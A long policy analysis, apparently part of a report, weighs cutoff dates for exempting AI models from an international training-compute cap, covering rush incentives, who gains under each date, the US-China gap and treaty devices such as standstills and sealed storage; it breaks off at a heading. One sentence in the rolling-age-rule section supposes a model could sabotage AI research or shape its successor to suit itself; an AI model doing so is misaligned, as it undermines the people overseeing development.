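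Anthropic also wants rules and hopes that its rivals will copy it. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and competition for staff pushes the others to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei had asked in September for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. A company with this strategy has a reason to slow down in public that a company opposed to regulation lacks, so Anthropic's behaviour is a poor guide to that of the whole industry.

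Six weeks is also short compared with the rush a cutoff might cause. At the growth rate used earlier, the size of the largest run increases by only about 20% in six weeks. Anthropic could start late and still train a larger model than it first planned.

A company that delays pretraining can still improve its models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning and to spend the time finding better training methods. A company can also do both during a voluntary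 delay.

Moving a run from 2026 into 2027 would have been a big risk for Anthropic if it had thought that a government might soon exempt only models already in training. It evidently thought such an early cutoff unlikely. The delay doesn't show what the company would do if a government were considering a late cutoff.

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a developer speeding up a training run to get ahead of a possible cap. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers seldom announce when a run starts or how large it will be, and one that was rushing would have good reason to keep quiet. Compute is also growing so quickly that outsiders would struggle to tell a rushed run from an ordinary one. A real test would require a published cap with a date. Researchers could then compare runs just above the cap with smaller ones, or compare developers in countries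 that plan to join the agreement with those elsewhere.

Such a test could come in 2027. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. If a bill with a late cutoff looked likely to pass, developers would have a reason to hurry for the first time.

### What predicts a rush

The table compares the cases on four features that should make a rush more likely.

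| Case | Known date | Product keeps its value after the rule | People could act quickly | Rule looked likely | Was there a rush? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, in legal trade |
| Mammals | Yes | Yes | Less easily | Often | Little or none |
| Coal | Yes | No | Mostly not | Yes, already law | Only at flexible plants |
| Dutch machines | Yes | Yes | Only if ASML had machines to spare | Yes | Perhaps a small one |
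| High-bandwidth memory | Not until December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably a large one |
| H20 chips | No | Yes | Partly | Uncertain | Large orders, mostly too late |
| AI training in autumn 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |

The ability to act quickly is the best-supported explanation for early action, because two studies found differences between groups within a single case. Reptile and mammal dealers faced the same procedure, but trade rose mainly in the animals that were easier to catch and ship. Under the same sulphur law, only the power plants free to buy on the spot market took more coal.

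The evidence for the other features is weaker because it comes from comparing very different markets. A large rush probably requires a product that lasts past the deadline, as memory chips and tortoises do but electricity from extra coal does not. The likelihood of the rule matters in theory, and the elephant proposals weakly suggest that it matters in practice, but none of these cases isolates its effect. A known date seems to matter less than one might expect, since Huawei and others stockpiled memory for months without knowing the date.

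A date would matter more for AI training than for memory purchases, because a developer that trains too early has to use older chips and algorithms, while memory bought six months early works just as well. American and Soviet nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium, and gun purchases before expected bans, also fit the general pattern of acting before a rule arrives.

A compute cap with its cutoff at entry into force would have most of these features. A trained model lasts, and developers have enough chips to enlarge a run quickly. The remaining features, the likelihood of the rule and its date, would be uncertain during the early talks, and most developers would probably carry on as planned. The risk of a rush to train models before the cutoff would be highest late in the process, once enough states had promised to ratify that developers expected the cap and could guess when it would start.

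We can't estimate from these cases how large that rush would be. The coal price fell by 9%, the reptile spikes varied from species to species, and Huawei may have bought several years' supply of memory. There are few cases, and researchers and journalists are more likely to write about a dramatic rush than about a deadline that passed quietly. None of this evidence confirms the threefold increase assumed earlier for a rushed training run.

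## Who gains and who loses from an earlier date?

The cutoff date determines how many models are exempt and who owns them, so developers, governments and the public can disagree about the date even if they all want a compute cap.

### Three developers and four dates

Suppose governments follow the same timetable as in the Heron example. They announce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March 2027, sign the treaty on 1 December 2027 and finish ratifying it on 1 March 2028. The treaty enters into force on 1 June 2028. A model is exempt if its training ended by the cutoff.

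Three hypothetical developers train models above the cap. Alder leads the industry, and its models grow about fivefold a year. Birch trains models of the same sizes but finishes each seven months after Alder. Cedar is a new company that finishes its first large model in February 2028.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training ends | Exempt if the cutoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 January 2026 | Any of the four dates |
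| Alder 2 | 10²⁷ | 1 January 2027 | Any of the four dates |
| Alder 3 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 October 2027 | Signature or later |
| Alder 4 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1 May 2028 | Entry into force |
| Birch 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 August 2026 | Any of the four dates |
| Birch 2 | 10²⁷ | 1 August 2027 | Signature or later |
| Birch 3 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 May 2028 | Entry into force |
| Cedar 1 | 10²⁶ | 1 February 2028 | Ratification or later |

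Once the cap applies, the largest model each company may use depends on the cutoff. Without an exemption, Cedar can use only models no larger than the cap.

| | Announcement | Signature | Ratification | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's largest model | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| Birch's largest model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Cedar's largest model | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
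| Alder's lead over Birch | 5 times | 3 times | 3 times | 2.7 times |
| Alder's lead over Cedar | 100 times | 300 times | 30 times | 80 times |
| Exempt models in total | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Alder keeps its largest model under the latest cutoff, entry into force, but has its biggest lead over Birch under the earliest, the announcement. It should therefore prefer the announcement if it mainly wants to outsell Birch, and entry into force if it wants to do things only a larger model can do.

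Birch wants any cutoff after 1 August 2027, when it finishes Birch 2. Its ideal cutoff would fall within the following two months, before Alder finishes Alder 3, because each company's largest model would then have been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A cutoff in December 2026 would also leave them level, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The size of the frozen lead therefore depends on which models each company has finished by the cutoff, and an early date does not always favour the leader.

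Cedar does best with a cutoff at ratification, a month after it finishes its first model. A cutoff at entry into force gives Cedar nothing more and lets Alder pull further ahead. But if Cedar expected to miss the cutoff anyway, it should prefer the announcement date, which leaves Alder's largest model 100 times the size of Cedar's instead of 300 times.

A government that knew these schedules could pick a date to help a favoured company. Lifland and colleagues argue that a compute-based slowdown is hard to abuse in this way because it applies to all frontier companies equally. That is true of a limit on the share of computing power each company spends on research, but not of an exemption with a cutoff date, because moving the date by a few weeks could deny the exemption to one company's best model without affecting its rival.

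### Users, the public and countries without large models

Users of existing models usually gain from a later date. A hospital that built a service on Alder 3 in late 2027 would have to replace the model by June 2028 if the cutoff were the announcement date. Users would probably also pay more under an early date, since Alder and Birch would own the only three exempt models. An early date does little harm to people who use only older models, because those models are exempt under all four dates.

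Nearly everyone is exposed to the risks of AI, so the public gains from an earlier date if the treaty still takes effect. A cutoff at entry into force would exempt eight models instead of three, and the largest exempt model would be eight times the size. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but people have had the least time to test the newest and largest models. The public loses, however, if an early date makes a major country refuse to join.

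Some people also see the concentration of power among a few companies as a danger in itself. An opinion article in Asia Times calls it arguably a greater threat than AI escaping human control. Someone who takes this view has to compare three exempt models owned by two companies with eight larger ones owned by three companies.

A country with no company near the cap has no models to grandfather under any of the dates. It should want an early date, since every month of delay widens the gap between the models foreign companies own and those its own companies will be allowed to train. It might still reject the treaty, as India rejected the division into nuclear and non-nuclear states, because an earlier date would reduce the inequality between countries with grandfathered models and those without, but not remove it.

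### Does an early date freeze the leader's advantage?

When the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, some critics suspected that they wanted to protect their position. In the personal blog post *Freeze the Board*, Tursor (2026) asks why the companies that are winning became interested in a freeze just as new technology began to threaten them. Tursor's examples include small models that beat the largest ones at specialised work, training spread across many sites, and governments that build their own AI infrastructure to avoid depending on American companies.

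The post offers no direct evidence of the companies' motives, and some of its examples suggest that a compute cap would not protect them well. Specialised models below 10²⁵ FLOP would stay legal, so challengers that build them could still compete. Training across many sites could help a small company reach the cap, though not exceed it. The criticism is much stronger for work that needs the largest models, because a newcomer could not legally use more computing power to match Alder 2.

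A newcomer could still catch up through better algorithms. If these reduce the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model trained within the cap would match Alder 2 in early 2031, about four years after Alder finished it. Alder 4 used 800 times the cap, so newcomers would need about six years to match it, until mid-2034. An early date therefore shortens the period in which newcomers can't match the exempt models. Progress might slow under a cap, since developers could no longer test new methods in very large runs, but that would delay both dates.

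Rivals can also learn from an exempt model by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, which developers loosely call distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that this can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. How well distillation works depends on the task. When DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion weights on the answers of its much larger R1, the small model scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, and 49.1% on difficult science questions, against 71.5%.

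Alder could limit this by choosing its customers carefully or keeping its best model to itself. If it also used that model to train its own smaller ones, its exemption would give it an advantage in new models that comply with the cap.

One way to judge a leading company's motives is to ask whether it would accept a cutoff that predates its latest model. Alder gives up little by supporting the announcement date, which secures a fivefold lead, but it would give up that lead by supporting 1 December 2026.

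### Who has the most chips during the gap?

A late date gives every developer the same legal right to train, but some can afford far more training than others. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The table understates this advantage because in it Birch keeps pace with Alder throughout. Suppose Alder has enough spare chips to triple Alder 4's training compute before entry into force, while Birch has none. Alder would then keep a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, eight times as much as Birch 3. Under the announcement cutoff, its lead would have been fivefold.

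Even without a rush, a follower whose training runs grow more slowly than the leader's falls further behind. If Alder's models grow fivefold a year and a rival's only threefold, a tenfold difference in size becomes 28-fold after two years. A shortage of chips gives the rival a reason to look for better methods, which may partly compensate. But Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can fully make up for the difference. Large companies find new methods too, and they can test them at a larger scale.

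The reply to the charge of favouring incumbents is therefore persuasive when chips are scarce and the gap is long, but weaker when a follower is about to finish a model and the gap is short. In the example, a cutoff five or six months after the announcement lets Birch finish Birch 2 and match Alder, which does not finish Alder 3 until 1 October.

### The distance between American and Chinese models

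An effective cap would need both the United States and China to agree. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). If they ever discuss a cutoff, each government will want to know how far apart the two countries' companies are, but estimates of that gap conflict.

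Some sources put China almost level with the United States in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 15% early in the year to about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. A dean at Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China was two to three months behind.

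Other measures show a longer delay. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. In Epoch's figures for 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are four months behind the leading closed ones. The gap may now be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the delay could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

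Models that differ little on general tests can also differ greatly in a dangerous skill. The British and American government AI testing institutes examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

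The United States leads China by more in chips than in test scores. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up but noted that the United States owned far more AI chips, and more advanced ones. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027 (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figures also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

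If these figures are roughly right, a US government that cared only about its lead should want a late date. Its companies could use their extra chips throughout the gap, and they would own most of the largest exempt models. China should want an early date, soon after a strong Chinese release and before the next American data centres open. It might also want a low cap, because its companies are used to working with less computing power. These are inferences from each side's interests, and either government might reason differently. American officials, for example, might accept an early date because they fear what the largest models could do, whoever owns them.

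China's choice is harder if the seven-month estimate is more accurate. An announcement cutoff would then leave Chinese companies without a model as good as the best American ones, but a cutoff seven months later would also give American companies seven more months to improve theirs. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about the longer term, when Chinese chip production might catch up. A Chinese government that expected China to catch up might prefer a very long delay, or no treaty.

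All these estimates measure the gap while American companies are working at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a better question is how large the gap would be if those companies slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much from American technology obtained through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* also see other explanations for China's progress.

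Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Whether an early cutoff would do this depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on copying American models. If copying explains most of China's progress, Chinese companies would slow down too once American models stopped improving. Lifland and colleagues make this argument for American rules. But if Chinese companies can advance on their own, an American company that stopped at the announcement could lose its lead before the treaty bound anyone.

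### A state that joins years later

Suppose the treaty enters into force in June 2028 and a country stays out until June 2031. In June 2028, the country's largest company has a model of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it triples the size every year. By the time the country joins, the company's largest model has reached 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If the treaty uses the original announcement date for everyone, the company loses that model. If the cutoff is the day the country joins, the company keeps it, even though it is almost three times the size of Alder 2, the largest model that any original member kept. Had the country waited until 2033, the model would have reached 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Setting each country's cutoff at the day it joins therefore rewards waiting. Foreign developers could move their training to a country that is waiting so that they benefit too, and governments that were about to ratify would also have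 a reason to delay.

A common date avoids this, but the country must then accept a rule it did not help write and give up models its companies trained legally. Nobody can force it to agree, so accepting the original date is in effect a condition of joining. Whether that condition is fair depends partly on why the country stayed out. If it took part in the talks and left to keep training, it has little reason to complain. If the large powers wrote the treaty without inviting it, its objection deserves more weight, though its exclusion does not make its models any safer.

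Treaties have used both fixed dates and dates that depend on when a country joins. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 cutoff for conflicting laws applied only to original members. Countries that joined later could generally keep laws that existed on the date of their own accession agreement. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a separate baseline, their average consumption of the controlled chemicals from 1995 to 1997, with a ceiling per person. A developing country could not raise its baseline by joining later, but it could by using more of the chemicals in those three years.

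A later date for poorer countries would reduce safety more under a compute cap than under the Montreal Protocol, because an exempt model is harder to limit afterwards than a factory. Companies from rich countries could also rent data centres in poorer ones and claim the later date, unless the treaty assigned dates based on who controlled the training.

### Reliance, notice and surprise

Developers can argue that an early cutoff is unfair because they relied on the law as it stood. The strength of this argument depends on when they spent the money. Suppose Birch starts training Birch 2 on 1 February 2027, at a total cost of $1.4 billion. It spends a little over $200 million before the announcement four weeks later, and the other $1.2 billion afterward.

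Birch has a reasonable moral claim for the $200 million it spent before it had any warning. Its later spending was a bet that the treaty would fail or that the cutoff would move. Courts have sometimes let governments override both kinds of reliance, but the moral difference remains. Even so, the claim does not show that Birch should keep the model, since governments could repay the $200 million instead.

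The announcement does not force Birch to stop, either. It can finish the model and sell it for ten months, from August 2027 until the treaty enters into force. If the treaty fails, Birch can keep selling the model.

Fair notice requires more than a general sense that rules are coming. Developers have heard many warnings, including from their own staff. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a September blog post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Center for American Progress points out that the July letter from AI company employees did not define its proposed methods for pacing. Neither statement gave a date or a size of training run, so governments could not later fairly choose September 2026 as a cutoff on the ground that developers had been warned.

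Once governments publish the cap, the counting method and the date, a developer can no longer claim that the rule surprised it. It can still say it did not expect the treaty to take effect. That may be a sensible prediction, but a developer that profits if the prediction is right has a weak claim to protection if it is wrong.

The claim is stronger if the developer's own government had rejected the plan. If Britain announced a cutoff in March 2027 and the US president dismissed it the same day, an American company would know about the British date but could reasonably expect American law to stay as it was. A fair common date would therefore have to be set by a group of governments that included those of the main developers, or at least be a date by which those governments had publicly accepted the plan.

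Some companies may also learn the cutoff date before others. Governments would probably consult Alder before the announcement, and perhaps Birch, but not Cedar. Alder could then hurry to finish a model before a date that Cedar didn't know about. This is a serious objection to an announcement cutoff, because the companies that helped shape the rule would be best placed to avoid it. A later cutoff gives Cedar time to learn the date, but it also gives Alder more time to use its chips.

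A late date is also unfair to developers who show restraint. Suppose Alder takes the announcement seriously and cancels Alder 3 and Alder 4, while Birch continues as planned. With a cutoff at entry into force, Alder keeps a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and Birch keeps one trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so Alder loses its lead because it followed the rule early. With a cutoff at the announcement, Alder would have kept its lead, and Birch would have gained no lasting advantage from ignoring the announcement.

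## How could a treaty combine an early cutoff with protection against delay?

An announcement cutoff gets harder to defend the longer the treaty takes to enter into force. After three years, hospitals and companies may rely on models that the treaty would withdraw, and developers that held back may have lost many of their customers to those that did not. Regulators, trade negotiators and AI researchers have come up with five mechanisms that could help.

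### Control dates in American fisheries

The regional councils that manage American fisheries sometimes limit a fishery to boats that have fished there before. If newcomers learn of the plan early, they may land a few catches just to qualify for a permit. Councils therefore announce a control date at the start and warn that fishing after it may not count.

For example, the National Marine Fisheries Service made 1 August 2023 the control date for vessels of 60 feet or more that catch groundfish with pots in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands (NMFS 2023). The regional fishery council had not yet decided whether to limit access further.

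Councils can act this quickly because a control date doesn't commit them to anything. In a notice on Hawaii's charter fishing boats, NMFS said that the council might choose another date, judge boats by their records of landings or sales instead, or take no further action. Even boats that fished before the date have no guarantee of a place in the fishery. The Pacific Council's *Control date* gives West Coast fishers the same warning. Someone who expects the council to change its mind therefore has a reason to keep fishing.

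A control date can also become outdated before the rules take effect. The Pacific Council set 6 November 2003 as the control date for a new trawler quota system, but the system did not start until January 2011. Companies that wanted credit for more recent fishing sued, and a federal judge ruled that the fisheries service had not properly considered that fishing. The service reconsidered and kept its original dates, which an appeals court upheld in 2016. So an early date can hold up in court despite a seven-year delay, at least if regulators can explain why it is still fair.

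Governments could publish a control date for AI training on the day talks open, before they agree on a cap. They would still need to name a provisional limit so that developers could tell which training runs were at risk.

### Standstill promises

A standstill restrains the negotiating governments, whereas a control date warns companies. The best-known example began on 20 September 1986, when ministers in Punta del Este, Uruguay, opened a new round of world trade talks. Under GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986), each participant promised that from that day until the talks formally ended, it would not introduce trade restrictions that broke existing rules, go further than necessary when using restrictions the rules allowed, or take any trade measure to improve its negotiating position.

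The third promise would fit talks on a compute cap well, since it rules out the behaviour in Beccherle and Tirole's model, where regions pollute more before a negotiation so that they get a better deal. The ministers also promised a "rollback", meaning that by the end of the talks they would remove restrictions that already broke the rules. Any participant could report a suspected breach to a surveillance body.

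SUNS (1986), a trade news service, pointed out that the standstill did not cover many "grey area" measures, which had no basis in the rules but were perhaps not illegal. Governments could therefore keep making informal deals to limit one another's exports.

By October 1988, participants had filed 22 notifications about the standstill, most of them about industrial countries, according to *ROLLBACK "UNDERSTANDINGS" SO FAR A DEAD LETTER* (Raghavan, 1988). The surveillance body had not managed to decide whether any of these measures was a violation, and no government had corrected a measure because of its work. Some participants argued that the promises were merely political, so the body could not reach legally binding conclusions. *WAY FORWARD HAS TO BE FOUND", SAYS SURVEILLANCE BODY* (Raghavan, 1988) reported that the body recommended a "substantive evaluation" for July 1989, almost three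 years after the promise.

The rollback went worse. Governments had received 18 requests to remove old restrictions but had made no firm undertakings. A GATT spokesman admitted in June 1988 that "the rollback has been a failure" (Raghavan, 1988, *ROLLBACK COMMITMENT HAS BEEN A FAILURE*). It seems easier to get governments to refrain from something new than to give up something they have, which is a reason to settle the treatment of new AI models before companies own them.

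The number of complaints does not show how many restrictions the standstill prevented. GATT's *MEETING ON 21 JUNE 1988* (1988) records that Canada's delegate had planned to object to a European proposal on import levies for buckwheat, millet and canary seed, but understood that Europe had already dropped it. The prospect of a complaint may or may not have contributed to that. A legislature also may not keep a standstill that its government has promised. At the same session, European delegates complained about a bill in California's senate, and the American delegate said the administration was fighting "Buy America" bills in Congress with limited success.

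Ministers had planned to finish within four years, but they did not sign the final agreements until April 1994. A promise that lasts until talks end can therefore run much longer than negotiators expect.

A later standstill was easier to check because it covered a single kind of measure. Several countries had introduced digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large online companies. Under the October 2021 deal that also produced the global minimum tax, a new treaty would replace these taxes. In the statement reproduced by the OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework (2022), governments promised not to impose newly enacted taxes of this kind from 8 October 2021 until the end of 2023 or the date the treaty took effect, whichever came first.

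The UK government's *Joint statement* (2021) set out a compromise between the United States and five European countries with older taxes. The five could keep those taxes until the new rules took effect, but agreed to make an allowance for part of the tax that companies owed in the meantime, as EY's *Six-country Joint Statement on transitional approach to existing unilateral measures* (2021) explains. The six governments later extended the arrangement, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *UPDATED JOINT STATEMENT*.

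Countries mostly kept this promise. No G7 country enacted a new digital services tax before the end of 2023. Colombia passed a tax on foreign digital businesses in December 2022, but it took effect on 1 January 2024, the day after the promise expired.

### Cutoffs that lapse

The digital tax treaty was late, so in July 2023 governments offered to extend the standstill through 2024 if at least 30 jurisdictions signed the treaty by the end of 2023. Those jurisdictions also had to be home to at least 60% of the parent companies the treaty would cover, according to the OECD's *outcome statement on the two pillar solution* (2023). The OECD's *138 countries and jurisdictions agree historic milestone to implement global tax deal* reported 138 supporters. Canada was one of three countries that did not agree, according to BDO's *OECD Issues Progress Report on Two-Pillar Plan*.

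Governments never opened the treaty for signature, so nobody met the condition. Canada passed its own tax in June 2024 and applied it to revenue from January 2022, as it had said it would if the treaty was late. It dropped the tax a year later under American pressure, the day before the first payments were due.

A deadline of this kind, like the Australian Senate's six-month rule for announced tax changes, limits how long people have to plan around a law that may never pass. It would especially help an AI developer that had postponed a training run, because the developer would know the longest it might have to wait.

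But a lapsing cutoff lets opponents defeat it by doing nothing. The United States is home to nearly half of the companies the tax treaty would have covered, so other governments could hardly reach 60% without it. If an AI cutoff lapsed unless both the United States and China had signed by a certain day, either could free its own companies by stalling.

### Duties that reach back ninety days

Dumping means exporting a product at less than its normal price. When a country suspects dumping and opens an investigation, importers have a reason to bring in as much as they can before any duty applies. The World Trade Organization rules that implement *GATT 1994 Article VI* directly address this rush.

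The importing country must normally wait at least 60 days after opening the investigation before it can charge a provisional duty. It can later apply the final duty to goods that arrived up to 90 days before the provisional duty took effect. To do so, it must show both that the exporter had a history of harmful dumping or the importer knew, or should have known, about it, and that massive imports in a short time were likely to seriously undermine the final duty. A rapid build-up of stock counts as evidence, and importers must have a chance to comment.

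Suppose a country opens an investigation on 1 March and imposes a provisional duty on 1 July. The final duty can apply to goods that arrived as early as 2 April, so an importer may have to pay it on goods that arrived on 10 April but not on goods that arrived on 20 March. The duty can never apply to goods that arrived before the investigation opened, so every importer it affects had some notice. If the investigators find no dumping, they return the deposits.

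It is difficult to prove that a harmful surge occurred. In 2012 the US Commerce Department found that imports of Chinese solar cells had surged, but the International Trade Commission did not find that the surge would seriously undermine the duties, so the duties did not apply retroactively.

It would be harder still with AI, because inspectors would have to separate front-running from ordinary growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run becomes about 50% bigger every 90 days even when nobody is rushing. Ninety days is also short compared with a large training run. Suppose the states in the Heron example applied their cap provisionally from signature on 1 December 2027 and reached back 90 days, to 2 September. Heron, which finished on 1 September, would keep its exemption, but Egret, which finished on 1 November, would lose it. If the states counted back from entry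 into force on 1 June 2028 instead, both models would be exempt.

### Rules with no single date to beat

A rolling age rule restricts each model for a fixed time after its training ends. Lifland and colleagues proposed one in August 2026. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only after a waiting period, for which their best guess was nine months. They wanted to slow the process of AI helping to build better AI, and to delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

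Under this rule, Egret's developer could start using the model for research on 1 August 2028, nine months after training ended. Finishing Egret a month sooner would move that date a month earlier, but would not give the model a permanent right that later models lacked. The rule also needs no exemption when it takes effect, since older models already meet it and newer ones soon will.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary rule of the same kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and treats the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The wait does slow Anthropic's development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November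 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

How early the cutoff falls matters a lot. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 14-day-old model has about 6% less of it than the newest model, while a nine-month-old model has about 70% less.

An age rule would not replace a compute cap, however. A company could train a model with a thousand times more compute than the cap would allow and sell it the same day, as long as it kept the model out of its own research for nine months. Auditors would also have to tell research from ordinary work, which is difficult when the same model fixes bugs in both a payment system and training software. And a company could declare a model finished and keep improving it through post-training during the nine months, unless the rule restarted the waiting period after large changes.

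### What should happen to models trained in the gap?

A treaty with an early cutoff has to say what the owner of a non-exempt model must do with it.

**Deletion** removes almost all the reward for rushing, but inspectors can't prove that no copy is left. At two bytes per weight, Egret's 670 billion weights take about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Deletion is also permanent. If the treaty collapsed a year later, companies in countries that had obeyed it would have lost their models, while companies elsewhere kept theirs.

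**Sealed storage** avoids that. The owner encrypts the weights, and the owner and the inspectors each keep part of the key, so neither can decrypt them alone. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored most of them under international monitoring. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran put some of them back to work. A country may be more willing to accept storage because it is reversible, but for the same reason a developer with a valuable model in storage would profit if the treaty collapsed. Hidden copies are as much of a problem with storage as with deletion.

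**Use without further training** is the least restrictive treatment, and close to what the MIRI draft allows for older models. Lifland and colleagues' simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies could, for example, use all their computing power to serve customers. They think inspectors could enforce this fairly easily. But applying this treatment permanently to models from the gap would remove nearly all of the early cutoff's effect, because a developer earns most of its money by selling access to a model. Other companies could also train new models on the model's answers.

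**Case-by-case approval** lets an official body judge each model by its risk. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit, with outside assessors, the ideal form of regulation. For instance, a government might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Developers would then gain by choosing safer designs, which they would not under a deletion rule. Lifland and colleagues warn that such a system takes longer to prepare, and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it more easily because risk assessments are subjective.

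Developers will also guess how many models the body will approve. In the earlier example of a late cutoff, tripling a large run paid off if the exempt model was worth more than about $6.2 billion. That threshold rises to about $16 billion if the developer expects the body to approve 40% of the models from the gap, and to $124 billion if the developer expects it to approve 5%. A lenient approval process can therefore restore the incentive to enlarge runs, even with an early cutoff.

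| Treatment | Reward left for rushing | If the treaty collapses | Hardest part to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Almost none | The owner has lost the model | Finding hidden copies |
| Sealed storage | Little while the treaty lasts | The owner gets the model back | Finding hidden copies |
| Use without further training | Most of it | The owner has lost little | Stopping others from training on its answers |
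| Case-by-case approval | Depends on the expected approval rate | Depends on the decision | Resisting political pressure |

Whichever treatment negotiators choose, an early cutoff deters developers only if they expect governments to enforce it. A developer can make enforcement less likely by offering a new model cheaply to hospitals, schools and ministries between the announcement and entry into force, so that switching it off would hurt voters. Governments could respond by keeping such models out of public services until the treaty is settled, and by requiring sellers to tell customers that the model may be withdrawn.

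### A sample clause

The following clause combines an early cutoff with sealed storage, case-by-case approval and two deadlines. It uses the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and the announcement on 1 March 2027 from the earlier examples.

> 1. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is exempt if its training ended by the cutoff date of 1 March 2027.
> 2. When this treaty enters into force, the owner of any other model above that limit shall stop using it and place every copy of its weights in sealed storage. After nine months, the technical body may allow the model to be used, but not trained further, if independent assessors find the risk acceptable.
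> 3. If the treaty enters into force after 1 September 2028, the cutoff date moves forward by one month for every three full months of delay.
> 4. The cutoff date lapses if the negotiating governments have not published a full draft by 1 September 2027, or if the treaty has not entered into force by 1 March 2031.

Governments would have to publish all four paragraphs with the announcement and copy them into the treaty later, because developers need to know the deadlines during the talks. They could add an exemption for training runs already under a binding contract. Owners would also need to prove when training ended, for example with data-centre logs and digital fingerprints of the saved weights deposited with a regulator at the time.

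The nine-month wait in paragraph 2 comes from the rolling age rule. It gives assessors time to test a model, and it means that even an owner who is confident of approval loses most of a year's sales.

Paragraph 3 is a compromise between a fixed cutoff date and one that moves a month for every month of delay. If the date were fixed, a long delay would leave governments trying to withdraw models that people had used for years, and developers might doubt that governments would follow through. But stalling would be as rewarding under a date that moved month for month as it is under an entry-into-force cutoff.

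Paragraph 2 has a serious loophole, because nobody can seal a model whose weights are already on the internet. A developer could keep a model in use by publishing it during the gap, though the developer would lose the right to sell it. A narrow standstill would help. The negotiating governments could promise, perhaps in the planned G20 compact, to stop their companies from publishing the weights of models above the proposed cap until the talks end. Publication is easy to see, so this promise would be easier to monitor than the one made at Punta del Este.

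### Three ways the talks could go

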